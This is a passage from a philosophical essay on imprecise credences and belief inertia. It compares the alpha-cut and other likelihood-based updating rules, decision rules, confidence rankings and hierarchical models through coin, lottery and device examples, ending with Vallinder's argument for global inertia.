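Cattaneo (2013), in *Continuous updating rules for imprecise probabilities*, credits Serafín Moral and Luis de Campos with a similar rule in 1991. Bradley brought the alpha-cut into the philosophical debate about inertia with *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*. He argues that this small change restores learning but preserves only a weaker kind of coherence.

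In the component example, a component from a sound batch is ten times as likely to pass a test as one from a faulty batch. Suppose the range for "sound" is (0, 1) and α is 0.05. After one passed test, the rule discards nothing, because even a member that put the probability of "sound" near 0 gave the pass a tenth of the highest probability. After two passes, such a member gave the evidence only a hundredth of the highest probability. The rule now discards every member that began below about 0.04, and the range for "sound" narrows to between 0.81 and 1. After three passes, the lower end is 0.98.

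Economists have studied the same rule under the name likelihood-ratio updating. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) shows that an intermediate threshold can lead to a conclusion that neither extreme gives. Kate is considering three outcomes, r, b and y, and the priors in her set that favour b over r also give y a high probability. She then learns that y did not occur. Memberwise conditioning leaves her with the same range of probabilities for r and b, and the maximum-likelihood rule gives each of them exactly one half. An intermediate threshold discards some of the priors that favoured b, because they gave y a high probability, so she leans towards r.

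*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) describes another compromise, in which the shape of the credal set also affects which priors are kept. The two rules can lead to different choices even after a single piece of evidence.

### What the alpha-cut gives for a coin

Suppose that a credal set contains every distribution over a coin's chance of heads, including those that are certain of one value. After h heads in n tosses, the likelihood of the record, if the chance is x, is

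L(x) = x^h · (1 − x)^(n − h).

L(x) is highest when x equals the observed frequency, h/n. Each member's probability for the record is the average of L(x) over its distribution. The member that was certain of h/n has the highest average, so the rule keeps the members whose average is at least α · L(h/n).

The new range for heads on the next toss then consists of exactly those chances whose likelihood is at least α times the maximum. Half of the proof is immediate, since for any such chance x, the member that was certain of x survives and gives heads a probability of x.

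The other half has to show that no survivor ends up outside that range. Let A be a survivor's average of L(x) before conditioning, and let r be its credence in heads afterwards, which is the average of x over its updated distribution. Conditioning multiplies the density at each x by L(x)/A, so the updated average of 1/L(x) is at most 1/A. The function 1/L(x) is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. According to Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at an average is never greater than the average of its values. Therefore

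1/L(r) ≤ updated average of 1/L(x) ≤ 1/A,

which means that L(r) is at least A. Since the member survived, A is at least α · L(h/n), and so is L(r).

With α at 0.05, the range is about 0.461 to 0.539 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and about 0.875 to 0.922 after 900 heads. The result is the same, apart from the endpoints, if the set contains only the beta priors, because heavy enough beta priors come arbitrarily close to certainty about a particular chance.

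The prior with mean 0.11 and weight 7,778, which still gave heads a probability of 0.2 after 900 heads, is discarded. By the inequality above, it gave the record a probability of at most L(0.2), which is less than 1/10^497 of the highest probability given by any prior in the set. The same bound applies to any prior that ends at 0.2, so none can keep 0.2 in the range without having predicted the record this badly.

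The alpha-cut and a ceiling on prior weight also narrow the range at different rates. The table compares the width of the range when half the tosses land heads.

| Tosses | Alpha-cut, α = 0.05 | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.167 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.241 | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.0020 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |

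Bradley estimates from a graph that the alpha-cut's range shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n. When half the tosses land heads, the exact width is √(1 − α^(2/n)), which is close to √(2 ln(1/α)/n) for large n, so halving the width takes about four times as many tosses. Under a ceiling, the width s/(n + s) eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many. Even the ceiling of 100 gives a narrower range than the alpha-cut beyond about 1,500 tosses.

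The faster rate is not necessarily better. With a ceiling of 2, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses give a range from 0.499 to 0.501. But a coin with a 0.52 chance of heads would land heads 500 times or fewer in about 11% of such samples, so the record hardly rules it out. The ceiling's narrow range shows only that the members' average estimates agree, since each member is still uncertain about the chance itself. The alpha-cut's range shows which chances are reasonably compatible with the record, and it shrinks at the same rate as sampling error, 1/√n.

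Cattaneo says a "huge advantage" of the alpha-cut is that people can start from a vacuous prior and still reach non-trivial conclusions. They can if the prior is vacuous only about the coin's chance and the tosses are independent given that chance under every function in the set. But if the prior is the set of all probability functions, some of them give the observed record probability 1, so no threshold can discard them, and their probabilities for heads on the next toss still range from 0 to 1.

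Priors that predict a sudden change in a machine's behaviour survive for the same reason. The alpha-cut cannot distinguish between priors that assigned the same probability to the past evidence and differ only in their predictions about the future.

### Choosing alpha

Bradley thinks the choice of α, like the choice of a ceiling, can depend on a person's attitude to epistemic risk. But α is more clearly connected to error, because if a coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, one can calculate how often the range will contain that chance in long samples. The percentages below use the standard large-sample approximation.

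| α | Range after 500 heads in 1,000 | How often the range contains the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.493 to 0.507 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 0.488 to 0.512 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.481 to 0.519 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 0.461 to 0.539 | 98.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.441 to 0.559 | 99.98% |

A high α therefore gives a narrow range that will often miss the true value. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), which applies the alpha-cut to machine-learning models, includes an example in which the best estimate is 0.6 and a cut at α = 0.9 excludes the true value.

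A person may also doubt the data. *In all LikelihoodS* (2023) uses the alpha-cut in a kind of machine learning where some training labels are guesses. It suggests keeping more priors the less one trusts those labels, to avoid rejecting a hypothesis because of data that may be faulty. This amounts to lowering α.

The percentages are only a guide for samples like these, and the rule works less well with very small samples. *Ambiguity Coherence and Performance*, by William Peden, Mantas Radzvilas and colleagues, points out that a high α can discard a reasonable prior after one observation. Suppose that the highest probability for heads in a set is 0.99 and α is 0.75. If the first toss lands heads, the rule discards every prior that gave heads a probability below about 0.74. This includes priors that gave heads 0.5, and even one that gave it 0.7 and so made heads more likely than tails.

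Setting α at 0.5 would keep the fair-coin prior but not the fair-die prior, which gives each face a probability of only 1/6. Someone who started with every prior over a die's chances would discard the fair one after a single roll. The more possible outcomes there are, the lower α has to be to prevent this, so no single value works for every problem. Peden and colleagues also question Bradley's description of the discarded priors as the "most wrong", because a single roll gives little reason to think the fair-die prior is wrong.

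### One cut or many

The order of the evidence doesn't affect memberwise conditioning, but it can greatly affect the alpha-cut. For example, suppose the set contains all distributions over a coin's chance of heads, α is 0.75, and the coin lands heads once and tails once.

| How the person applies the rule | Range for heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| After each toss, with heads first | 0.5625 to 0.8125 |
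| After each toss, with tails first | 0.1875 to 0.4375 |
| Once, to both tosses together | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The first two ranges do not overlap, although the person has seen one head and one tail in both cases. If heads comes first, the highest probability any member gave it is 1, so she discards every member that gave it less than 0.75. Among the remaining members, the highest probability for tails on the next toss is 0.25, so when tails comes up she keeps any member that gave it at least 0.1875. Members biased towards heads can meet this threshold, but she has already discarded the member that gave heads a probability of 0.5.

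Repeated cuts can also be too lenient. Suppose a coin lands heads 200 times in a row. The member that is certain the chance of heads is 0.75 gives each head exactly three-quarters of the highest probability, so it survives every cut, and the range stays at [0.75, 1] from the first toss onwards. But this member gave the whole run a probability of about 1 in 10^25, whereas another gave it a probability of 1. A single cut after all 200 tosses would discard it and leave a range from about 0.9986 to 1. Repeated cuts can therefore keep a member that predicts each toss moderately badly, although they can discard a member for one bad prediction, however good its overall record.

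Bradley calls these two procedures iterative updating and updating on the total evidence. The second makes the order of the tosses irrelevant in the coin example, but a person must return to her original credal set whenever she learns something new, and she may have to bring back members she had set aside. After one head, her range is [0.75, 1]. After the tail, it is [0.25, 0.75], and the set again includes the member that expected a fair coin.

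Cattaneo does this with what he calls a hierarchical model. The person keeps every member and gives each a score proportional to the probability it gave to all the evidence so far. When new evidence arrives, she multiplies each score by the probability the member gave to that evidence. She applies α only when she needs a range, so an early result never permanently removes a member.

### Two lotteries

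The alpha-cut can lead to a sure loss even if one updates on the total evidence. Bradley describes an example, which he credits to Cattaneo, in which this happens after a single piece of evidence.

Lotteries A and B each have n tickets. Lottery A is fair, but nothing is known about how lottery B's organisers choose the winner. Lottery A is drawn if a fair coin lands heads, and lottery B if it lands tails. Someone then announces the winning number, but not which lottery it came from. How confident should a person be that the coin landed heads?

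Before the announcement, every member of her set gives heads a probability of 1/2. For the announced ticket, let b be the probability that a member gives it if the draw is from lottery B. That member's probability for the announcement was

(1/2) · (1/n) + (1/2) · b.

Since b can be anything up to 1, the upper probability of the announcement was (n + 1)/(2n). A member survives only if it gave the announcement at least α times this. Its new credence in heads is the probability of heads and the announcement together, 1/(2n), divided by its probability for the announcement. For every survivor, this is at most

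(1/(2n)) / (α(n + 1)/(2n)) = 1/(α(n + 1)).

Bradley gives the upper limit on the agent's credence in heads as 1/(2nα), where n is the number of tickets, but the definition of the alpha-cut leads to 1/(α(n + 1)). With 100 tickets and an α of 0.05, her credence falls from 0.5 to at most 0.198, whichever ticket wins.

She can now accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Before the announcement, she pays 49 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin landed heads. The bet has a small expected profit under every prior in her set. Afterwards, every remaining prior gives tails a probability of at least 0.802, so she pays 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin landed tails. She has spent $1.29 and will get back one dollar however the coin landed.

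To survive in this example, a member must have given the announced ticket a probability of at least 0.0405 in lottery B. No member can do this for more than 24 of the 100 tickets, because the probabilities add up to 1. But for each ticket, the set contains some members that gave it a high probability. The rule therefore keeps a different group of members for each announcement, and in every group the members make it probable that the draw came from B. Memberwise conditioning would also keep the members that the rule discards, so her range for heads would dilate to (0.01, 1), which still includes one half.

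The rule effectively lets her choose a theory of lottery B after seeing the result. It discards the member that treated B as fair, because that member gave the winning ticket a probability of only 0.01, and keeps members that happened to give that ticket a higher probability.

Lowering α to 2/(n + 1) or less, which is about 0.0198 for 100 tickets, prevents this particular loss. But for any fixed α, the loss recurs in a lottery with enough tickets. When α is 0.05, 40 tickets are enough. Bradley suspects that some sufficiently low α will avoid sure loss in any problem with finitely many possible observations, but leaves the question open.

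Cattaneo accepts the incoherence in exchange for the rule's advantages. He says no rule can always keep later probabilities coherent with earlier ones if it also learns successfully from vacuous priors and never changes its results abruptly when the credal set changes slightly. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, observe more generally that anyone who updates an imprecise model must choose between rules. These rules often lead to incompatible conclusions, and they can produce sure losses, which conditioning a precise credence cannot.

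Bradley also suggests that a person need not accept a series of bets just because she would accept each one separately. After buying the bet on heads, she could refuse the bet on tails because she sees that buying it too would guarantee a loss. Peden and colleagues reply that this works only if she remembers her earlier bets, whereas a precise Bayesian who conditions on her evidence avoids such losses even if she has forgotten her earlier bets. The need to remember makes Bradley's strategy harder to follow over a long period, but it does not show that the strategy is irrational.

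### Simulated bets

In their essay for the BSPS, Mantas Radzvilas, William Peden and Francesco De Pretis summarise the results of simulations they used to test whether imprecise credences lead to good decisions. In each game, a player sees four new tosses of a coin and then a random price between 0 and 1. Betting on heads costs this price and returns 1 if the coin lands heads. Betting on tails costs 1 minus the price and returns 1 if it lands tails. The player can also abstain. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and the players remember all the earlier tosses. The chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the coin.

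The precise player, called Stan, started with a beta prior of mean one half and weight 2, and always made the choice with the highest expected winnings. The imprecise players started with a wide set of priors and used nine decision rules between them. Stan won significantly more on average, most clearly on coins with a strong bias. Some imprecise players matched Stan on the other coins, but none did better. Stan was also best at avoiding net losses, even though caution is supposed to be a strength of several of the imprecise rules. Players who abstained missed winnings that could have covered their later losses.

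*Ambiguity Coherence and Performance* adds players that use a version of the alpha-cut, with α at 0.75. The credal sets in these tests run from a beta prior with mean 0.01 to one with mean 0.99, both with a weight of 100. The players use the Optimist rule, which counts a choice's highest expected winnings three times as much as its lowest. Players using this rule had done best among the imprecise players in earlier tests.

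The alpha-cut player did no better than the player who conditioned every member, and both did worse than Stan on strongly biased coins. One variant used only the range for whichever side had landed more often. It caught up with Stan on those coins but did worse on the others. The only imprecise player to match Stan throughout used confidence intervals with an unusually high error rate of 0.5 instead of a credal set.

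Peden and colleagues see a dilemma in which a wide credal set represents ignorance better but leads to worse bets. A short calculation, which is not theirs, suggests a different explanation for the worse bets. When a player's range for tails mirrors the range for heads, the Optimist rule means betting on heads if the price is below the midpoint of the range for heads, and on tails if it is above. After h heads in n tosses, the midpoint in these tests is (h + 50)/(n + 100). This is the credence of a precise Bayesian whose prior has a mean of one half and a weight of 100, so the imprecise player bets exactly as Stan would with a prior fifty times as heavy.

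One can also calculate what a poor estimate costs. If the coin's chance of heads is b and a player switches from heads to tails at a price of c, the expected winnings per game are

b² − b + 1/2 − (b − c)².

The best switching price is b, and any other price reduces the winnings by the square of its difference from b. The table shows the expected winnings in a single game at different stages of a test.

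| Game | Stan, chance 0.9 | Optimist, chance 0.9 | Stan, chance 0.5 | Optimist, chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.262 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Someone who knew the coin's chance would expect 0.410 per game in the first case and 0.250 in the second. The heavier prior does worse when the coin is strongly biased, because it takes many tosses to move the midpoint away from one half. Over all 1,000 games with the coin whose chance is 0.9, the Optimist player expects to win about 3 less than Stan, out of a possible 410, and nearly all of that difference comes from the early games.

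These results are evidence against heavy priors, but not against wide ranges. Suppose the Optimist player used Bradley's set with a ceiling of 2, which starts with a range of (0, 1). After h heads in n tosses, the midpoint would be (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Stan's credence. The player would then place the same bets as Stan in every game, despite starting with the widest possible range.

We also learn little about Cattaneo's rule from the 2025 tests, because their alpha-cut player uses a different rule. It compares members' current credences in the outcome of the bet, not the probabilities they gave to the evidence. It then raises the bottom of the range for the outcome being bet on, whether heads or tails, to at least 0.75 times the top.

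The two ranges can then contradict each other. After three heads in four tosses, the player's range is about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. Even a very cautious player would then pay 0.6 each for a bet on heads and a bet on tails, spending 1.2 for a certain return of 1. Peden and colleagues present this as a serious problem for the alpha-cut. But Cattaneo's rule conditions a single group of surviving priors, so its lower probabilities for heads and tails cannot add up to more than 1.

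The two versions can also recommend opposite bets. In one of the paper's examples, a coin has landed heads in eight of nine tosses, and the price is 0.7. Stan's credence in heads is 0.82, so he bets on heads. The paper's alpha-cut player bets on tails, because the effects of raising the bottom of both ranges nearly cancel, leaving the switching price at about 0.53. With the same priors and α, Cattaneo's rule gives heads a range of about 0.795 to 0.945. The midpoint is 0.87, so an Optimist player using that rule would bet on heads, as Stan does.

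## Can extreme members be kept but given less say in decisions?

How much an extreme member affects a decision depends on the rule used to choose. Suppose a device has completed 1,000 runs without a failure, and someone has to decide whether to use it for one more job. The job earns her $100 if the device works and costs her $900 if it fails. If the probability of failure is x, her expected gain is 100 − 1000x dollars, which is positive only if x is below 0.1. She could also leave the device unused and earn nothing, or run it at half speed, which earns $40 if it works and costs $460 if it fails, for an expected gain of 40 − 500x dollars.

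With Bradley's ceiling of 2 on prior weight, the upper probability of failure would be about 0.002. Every member of her credal set would favour full speed, and any sensible decision rule would let her use the device. But if the set contains every beta prior for the chance of failure, x still ranges over (0, 1).

### Three decision rules

Maximin, which Gilboa and Schmeidler formalised in 1989, chooses the option whose lowest expected gain across the members is highest. Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected gain under every member. Levi's E-admissibility permits any option that has the highest expected gain under at least one member.

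| Rule | Full speed | Half speed | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | rejects | rejects | chooses |
| Maximality | permits | permits | permits |
| E-admissibility | permits | rejects | permits |

Under maximin, the members near 1 determine her choice. On these members, the expected gain is close to −$900 at full speed and −$460 at half speed, so she leaves the device unused.

The other two rules differ only over half speed. A member with x at 0.05 prefers half speed to leaving the device unused, and a member with x at 0.2 prefers it to full speed. Neither alternative beats half speed according to every member, so maximality permits it. The other rule excludes it because no member ranks it best of the three. Full speed is better whenever x is below 0.12, and leaving the device unused is better whenever x is above 0.08.

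The thousand successes don't change any of these verdicts, because the range for x was already (0, 1) before the first run. Maximin will never permit her to use the device, however many runs succeed. The other two rules do permit it, but they would also have permitted it before any testing.

### Larger sets for higher stakes

One response is to keep every member but use only some of them for each decision. Gärdenfors and Sahlin, in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982), give each probability function a degree of epistemic reliability, which is higher when more information supports the function. A person sets aside the functions that are not reliable enough for the decision at hand and applies maximin to the rest. The cut-off depends partly on her attitude to risk, and she can bring the excluded functions back for a later decision.

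To apply this to the device, she needs to know how a thousand successes change the reliabilities. She could make each function's reliability proportional to the probability it assigned to the record. With a cut-off at a fixed fraction of the highest reliability, she would then choose as if she had used the alpha-cut, but without discarding any functions.

*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) replaces the numbers with an order. A confidence ranking is a family of credal sets, each inside the next. A person has more confidence in a judgement if it is true of every member of a larger set. For example, suppose a million draws from one urn have come up black half the time, and nobody has drawn from a second urn. Every member of her smallest set might give black a probability of 1/2 for both urns, but in the larger sets only the first urn would keep that exact value.

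Hill's maxim is that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs to play a role in it. A "cautiousness coefficient" applies this by assigning each decision one of the sets, with larger sets for higher stakes. Richard Bradley (not Seamus Bradley, who proposed the ceiling) defends a similar approach in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017).

Hill (2021), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, adds a rule for learning:

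1. Choose a probability threshold for each set in the ranking, with lower thresholds for larger sets.
2. In each set, keep the members that gave the evidence at least that probability.
3. Condition the members that remain.
4. If a set has no members left, drop it and rely on the next larger one.

The table applies this to the device, using three thresholds from one of Hill's examples plus a threshold of zero. It assumes the person began with no information about the device, so every level starts with the set of all distributions over the chance of failure. The last column gives the largest loss she would risk, under maximin, for a gain of $100.

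| Confidence level | Threshold | Upper probability of failure | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.0030 | $33,300 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.0046 | $21,700 |
| High | 0.001 | 0.0069 | $14,400 |
| Highest | 0 | 1 | none |

She would use the device at any of the first three levels if a failure would cost $900. At $20,000, she would use it at the medium level but not at the high level, so her decision depends on her cautiousness coefficient.

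The record still has no effect at the highest level. Hill accepts that people may act "as if there was no learning when the stakes are extremely high", and regards memberwise conditioning as the special case in which a person demands maximal confidence even for trivial decisions. This explains why inertia seems absurd for a bet on a coin. It is less reassuring when a device's failure would be a disaster, because that is when she would most want a long record of successes to count. She could set a threshold above zero for the highest level, but some members would then not affect any decision, and she would need a reason for excluding them.

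A fixed threshold would empty every set after a long enough record, as it did with the coin tosses. Hill therefore lets the thresholds vary with the evidence, and suggests that comparing likelihoods may be more reasonable than using the same threshold throughout. If a new drug has cured 75 of 100 patients, Hill thinks the trial supports high confidence that the next patient's chance of a cure is at least 0.25, but only limited confidence that it is at least 0.60. The likelihoods fit this ordering, since a chance of 0.60 makes the record about 146 times less probable than a chance of 0.75 does, and a chance of 0.25 makes it about 7 × 10^23 times less probable.

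The fourth step means that surprising evidence can make a person's credences less precise. Hill's example is an investor who relies on one model of the stock market for minor decisions, but is more confident of its parameter values than of the model. A crash that was almost impossible under the model removes the model from the lowest level. The investor then relies on a set of models with the same parameter values.

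Some evidence suggests that people learn at a moderate rate from a state of ignorance. Hill cites a 2019 experiment by Bland and Rosokha, which found support for an intermediate rule among subjects who were not Bayesians and little support for either extreme. But the experiments used small or medium stakes, and Hill knows of none that tests whether people learn less when the stakes are higher.

A confidence ranking is demanding to use because someone must supply the nested sets, the thresholds and the cautiousness coefficient. Helpfully, different people can supply different parts. Experts can say how confident they are in each judgement, while policymakers decide how much confidence a decision requires. Some institutions already report confidence in this way, and Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate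 Change and the US Defense Intelligence Agency as examples.

### Weighting the members

A person could give every member some weight instead of choosing which ones to consult. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, does this because evidence is often too vague to fix the ends of an interval. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which "about 30" are black and the rest are red or blue. The range of credences that a drawn ball is blue should not stop sharply at 0.7. Lyon therefore uses a fuzzy credal set, in which each probability function has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Lyon's own credence in rain on a certain day is a curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls smoothly on both sides.

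Evidence changes the values that the functions assign, but not the functions' degrees of membership. In the earlier example of a component from a sound or a faulty batch, a function that gives "sound" a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.909 after one passed test and keeps the same degree of membership. The whole curve shifts towards 1. Lyon counts this as learning even though every value between 0 and 1 keeps some membership.

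This helps with the device only if the stubborn priors had low membership to begin with. The beta prior with weight 20,000 and mean 0.9975 still gives failure a probability of 0.95 after the thousand successes, and it has the same degree of membership as before. If every function starts with the same degree of membership, the curve stays flat and there is no learning. Lyon acknowledges this, and also that any other starting curve is somewhat arbitrary. He answers that a person with no evidence about a proposition should have no credence in it, and that these models apply only once she has some evidence. This avoids the question of where an ignorant person should start, but she still has to choose a curve once the evidence comes in. Lyon says more work is needed on how a credence should match the character of the evidence.

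The weights respond to the evidence if they are themselves probabilities. Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, argues that inertia arises because memberwise conditioning ignores how well each member predicted the data. Lassiter proposes putting a prior over the members, so that conditioning multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to the evidence. The result is a hierarchical model, in which some probabilities depend on other uncertain quantities.

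The stubborn prior then loses its influence, as it did in the half-and-half mixture of two priors for the coin. Even if she starts with trillion-to-one odds on the stubborn prior over a uniform one, the thousand successes move practically all the weight to the uniform prior, because the stubborn prior gave them a probability below 1 in 10^1600. Her credence in a failure on the next run is then about 0.001.

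Lassiter argues that such a model can also represent ignorance, because a credence of 0.5 based on little evidence changes more readily than one based on a lot. Other defenders of precise credences gave a similar reply about Joyce's two coins.

The user has to supply the prior over the members, and Lassiter grants that the evidence may not determine which prior to use. He imagines a "superbaby" that has to choose a prior before it has any evidence. If it refuses because every choice is arbitrary, it will never learn anything, so it is rational to choose arbitrarily. This is a good argument against requiring evidence to justify every prior, but it supports an arbitrary ceiling on the weights in a credal set just as well. It does not show that the superbaby should settle on a single probability function.

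### Does weighting make the set precise again?

A prior over the members leaves nothing imprecise. If member i has weight w_i, and the weights are probabilities, the person's credence in a proposition X is the weighted average

w_1 · p_1(X) + w_2 · p_2(X) + …

An agent could give extreme members less say by taking a weighted average of all the members' probabilities. This average is itself a probability function, which assigns a single number to each proposition. The members then affect her choices only through the average, so she has gone back to the precise view that credal sets were meant to replace.

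Lassiter welcomes this result, but many people would rather bet on the urn with a million recorded draws than on the untouched one. If both credences in black are 1/2, an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between the two bets, even though the hierarchical model represents the urns differently. Lassiter concedes that hierarchical models with a standard decision theory cannot straightforwardly explain this preference, although he thinks that credal sets also lack a satisfactory decision theory.

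Defenders of credal sets can reply that a ranking need not consist of probabilities. A confidence ranking contains only an order, so it has no numbers to average, and Hill notes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin also need only the order of their reliabilities. This reply succeeds, since a person can prefer the familiar urn on the ground that her credence of 1/2 in black holds throughout a larger set.

Lyon instead replies that a function's degree of membership is not the probability that it is the correct one. That removes the reason for averaging, but we still need a rule for using degrees of membership in decisions.

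A third option is to be imprecise about the weights too. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, propose higher-order credal sets, which represent confidences about confidences, with an update rule meant to address both dilation and inertia. Memberwise conditioning alone would not be enough to prevent inertia at the higher level. Suppose a person allows every division of weight between the stubborn prior and the uniform one, except those that give either prior all the weight. Conditioning on the record multiplies the odds between the two priors by the same number in every division, so the range of possible weights for the stubborn prior stays at (0, 1), as the range for the component did.

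Hibshman and Weninger conjecture that if the higher-order sets contain all possible probability functions, the highest-order confidences approach a uniform distribution over the original credal set. If they are right, adding enough levels leads back to a single distribution over the members, as predicted in the objection.

### Updating without rescaling each member

Memberwise conditioning discards information about how well each member predicted the evidence, because it divides each member's probabilities by the probability that member assigned to the evidence. After the division, every member's probabilities add up to 1 again, including the stubborn prior's. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses may all be incomplete, also uses a worst-case decision rule, but its update rescales the whole set together instead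 of each member separately.

Let E be the evidence, let G be the gain that a member p expects from an option given E, and let K be what the person would have received if E had not occurred. After learning E, she values the option under that member at

p(E) · G + (1 − p(E)) · K.

She then chooses the option whose lowest value across the members is highest. (The theory also shifts and rescales the results, but in the same way for every member, so the order of the options stays the same.) Before the evidence, she would have used these same values to compare plans for what to do if E occurred, so she has no reason to abandon her plan when E occurs, unlike Mark, who would have accepted a bet on the painted coin before looking at it and refused it afterwards.

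A member that gave E a tiny probability assigns nearly the same value, K, to every option. Whether it still influences the choice depends on how K compares with the other possible results. The table uses the earlier example of the device and the set of all beta priors, leaving out half speed.

| K, the result if the record had been different | Lowest value of using the device | Lowest value of leaving it unused |
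|---|---|---|
| $100 | $99.63 | $0 |
| $0 | just below $0 | $0 |
| −$900 | −$900 | −$900 |

If K is $100, the best possible result, a member can lower an option's value only in proportion to the probability that member gave the record. The stubborn prior gave the record a very low probability, so it can hardly lower the value at all, and she uses the device.

K might more naturally be $0, since she would probably have left the device unused if it had failed during the tests. By worst-case reasoning she would then still reject the device, but by a margin of less than $10^−46. If leaving it idle after a clean record cost her even one cent, she would use it. With memberwise conditioning and maximin, that cost would have to reach $900 before she used the device.

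If K is −$900, the worst possible result, the members that gave the record the lowest probability determine the lowest values. Some beta priors gave it a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the two options tie, and the rescaling would require division by zero. If the set contained only the uniform prior and the stubborn one, the update would work, but the stubborn prior would determine the choice and she would not use the device. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore keeps the information that memberwise conditioning loses, but a member that predicted the evidence badly can still determine the choice if the person would have fared badly without that evidence.

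## Does exclusion go beyond the evidence?

Joyce's restrictions, the ceiling on prior weight and the alpha-cut all remove probability functions that the evidence has not refuted, so an evidentialist seems bound to object to them. But Vallinder argues that keeping all these functions leads to much more belief inertia than Joyce thought. Joyce accepted inertia for a coin of unknown bias. If Vallinder is right, Joyce has to accept it for nearly every proposition that the evidence does not prove or refute outright.

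### From one coin to nearly everything

Vallinder's argument for global belief inertia relies on four assumptions:

1. A person's credal set contains every probability function that is compatible with her total evidence, and no others.
2. Compatibility is objective, so it does not depend on who is judging.
3. Before she has any evidence, only weak constraints apply to the members of her set.
4. She updates by memberwise conditioning.

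The first assumption is Joyce's evidentialism. Under the third, Vallinder allows the principal principle, which covers known chances, and similar rules for deferring to experts. He also allows inferences from physical symmetry, such as from a coin's even shape to an equal chance of heads and tails. He is willing to grant regularity too, the rule that only impossible propositions get a probability of 0.

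None of these constraints limits how probable a member can make a contingent proposition, meaning one that could be true or false. By the principal principle, a member's probability for a proposition P is an average of the possible chances of P:

p(P) = ∫ x · f(x) dx,

where f is the member's density over the chance x. The principle settles what to believe once the chance is known, but it leaves f open. A member that is confident of a chance near 0.99 obeys it, and so does a member that is confident of a chance near 0.01. The rules about experts and symmetry are conditional in the same way. So before any evidence arrives, her range for every contingent proposition is the whole of (0, 1), or [0, 1] without regularity. Vallinder calls such a credence maximally imprecise.

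Vallinder accepts that the prior credal set is a fiction, since nobody has ever been without evidence, but he uses it to represent a person's ultimate standards for judging evidence. If Joyce says that someone who knows so little about the urn of unknown colours must be imprecise about it, he is also saying something about that person's standards. The first assumption therefore has to apply to those standards too.

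She could become more precise by learning that P is true, or by learning its chance. But people seldom learn chances directly outside textbook examples, and observed frequencies don't help her, as the coin of unknown bias showed. Symmetry helps only if she is confident that other factors, such as the size of the coin or the time of day, don't matter. That confidence depends on physical theories, which are contingent, so she is maximally imprecise about them as well. Experts don't help either, because she should not defer to a precise opinion that goes beyond the evidence, and she would also need some reason to think that the person was an expert.

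Vallinder goes through these routes one by one, so he may have missed one. A direct construction, which is not his, removes most of this doubt. Suppose E is any evidence that is compatible both with P having a chance of 1 and with P having a chance of 0. One function assigns probability 1 to the claim that E and P both had a chance of 1. Another assigns probability 1 to the claim that E had a chance of 1 and P a chance of 0. A mixture with a weight of 0.3 on the first function satisfies the principal principle and gives P a probability of 0.3 both before and after conditioning on E. Changing the weight produces any other value between 0 and 1. (If regularity applies, one can add a tiny share of a function that gives every possibility a positive probability, and adjust the weight to compensate.) These mixtures also gave E a prior probability of 1 or close to it, so even the alpha-cut would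 keep them.

This result is hard to accept. Vallinder's friend Jakob loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that Jakob will eat phaal tonight seems too low and 0.9 seems too high, but on this view both values stay in the range. A person can still be more confident of four heads in a row than of five, because every credence function in her set makes four more probable. But she can't be more confident that the next raven will be black than that it will be white, however many black ravens she has seen.

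### The dilemma

Vallinder admits that his conclusion is "almost a given" once the assumptions are in place. It depends mostly on the third assumption, which an evidentialist might try to strengthen, for example by requiring every member of the credal set to respond to evidence at a reasonable rate. But the principle of indifference was criticised for producing opinions the evidence did not support, and a rule that removes functions the evidence has not ruled out seems to do the same. If she instead let people choose among several prior credal sets, she would be permitting the kind of personal choice that she criticised in precise Bayesians who pick whatever prior they like.

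Some evidentialists would answer that we don't need a theory to see that certain credences are too precise. For example, our evidence plainly does not support an exact credence that Paris will have four millimetres of rain on 3 April 2237. Vallinder accepts the example but argues that it counts equally against a very narrow interval, so it does not separate precise credences from imprecise ones. It also does not show that the evidence supports only one interval. If several intervals are acceptable, the evidentialist has to explain why a sufficiently narrow one is not, and that does require a theory of how evidence supports credal sets.

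William Peden's *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* helps to show where the conflict lies, because it breaks evidentialism into separate demands. Three of them matter here:

- **Proportionality:** the strength of a belief should match the total evidence.
- **Uniqueness:** people with the same total evidence should have the same type of belief.
- **Exclusion:** nothing except the evidence should affect the belief.

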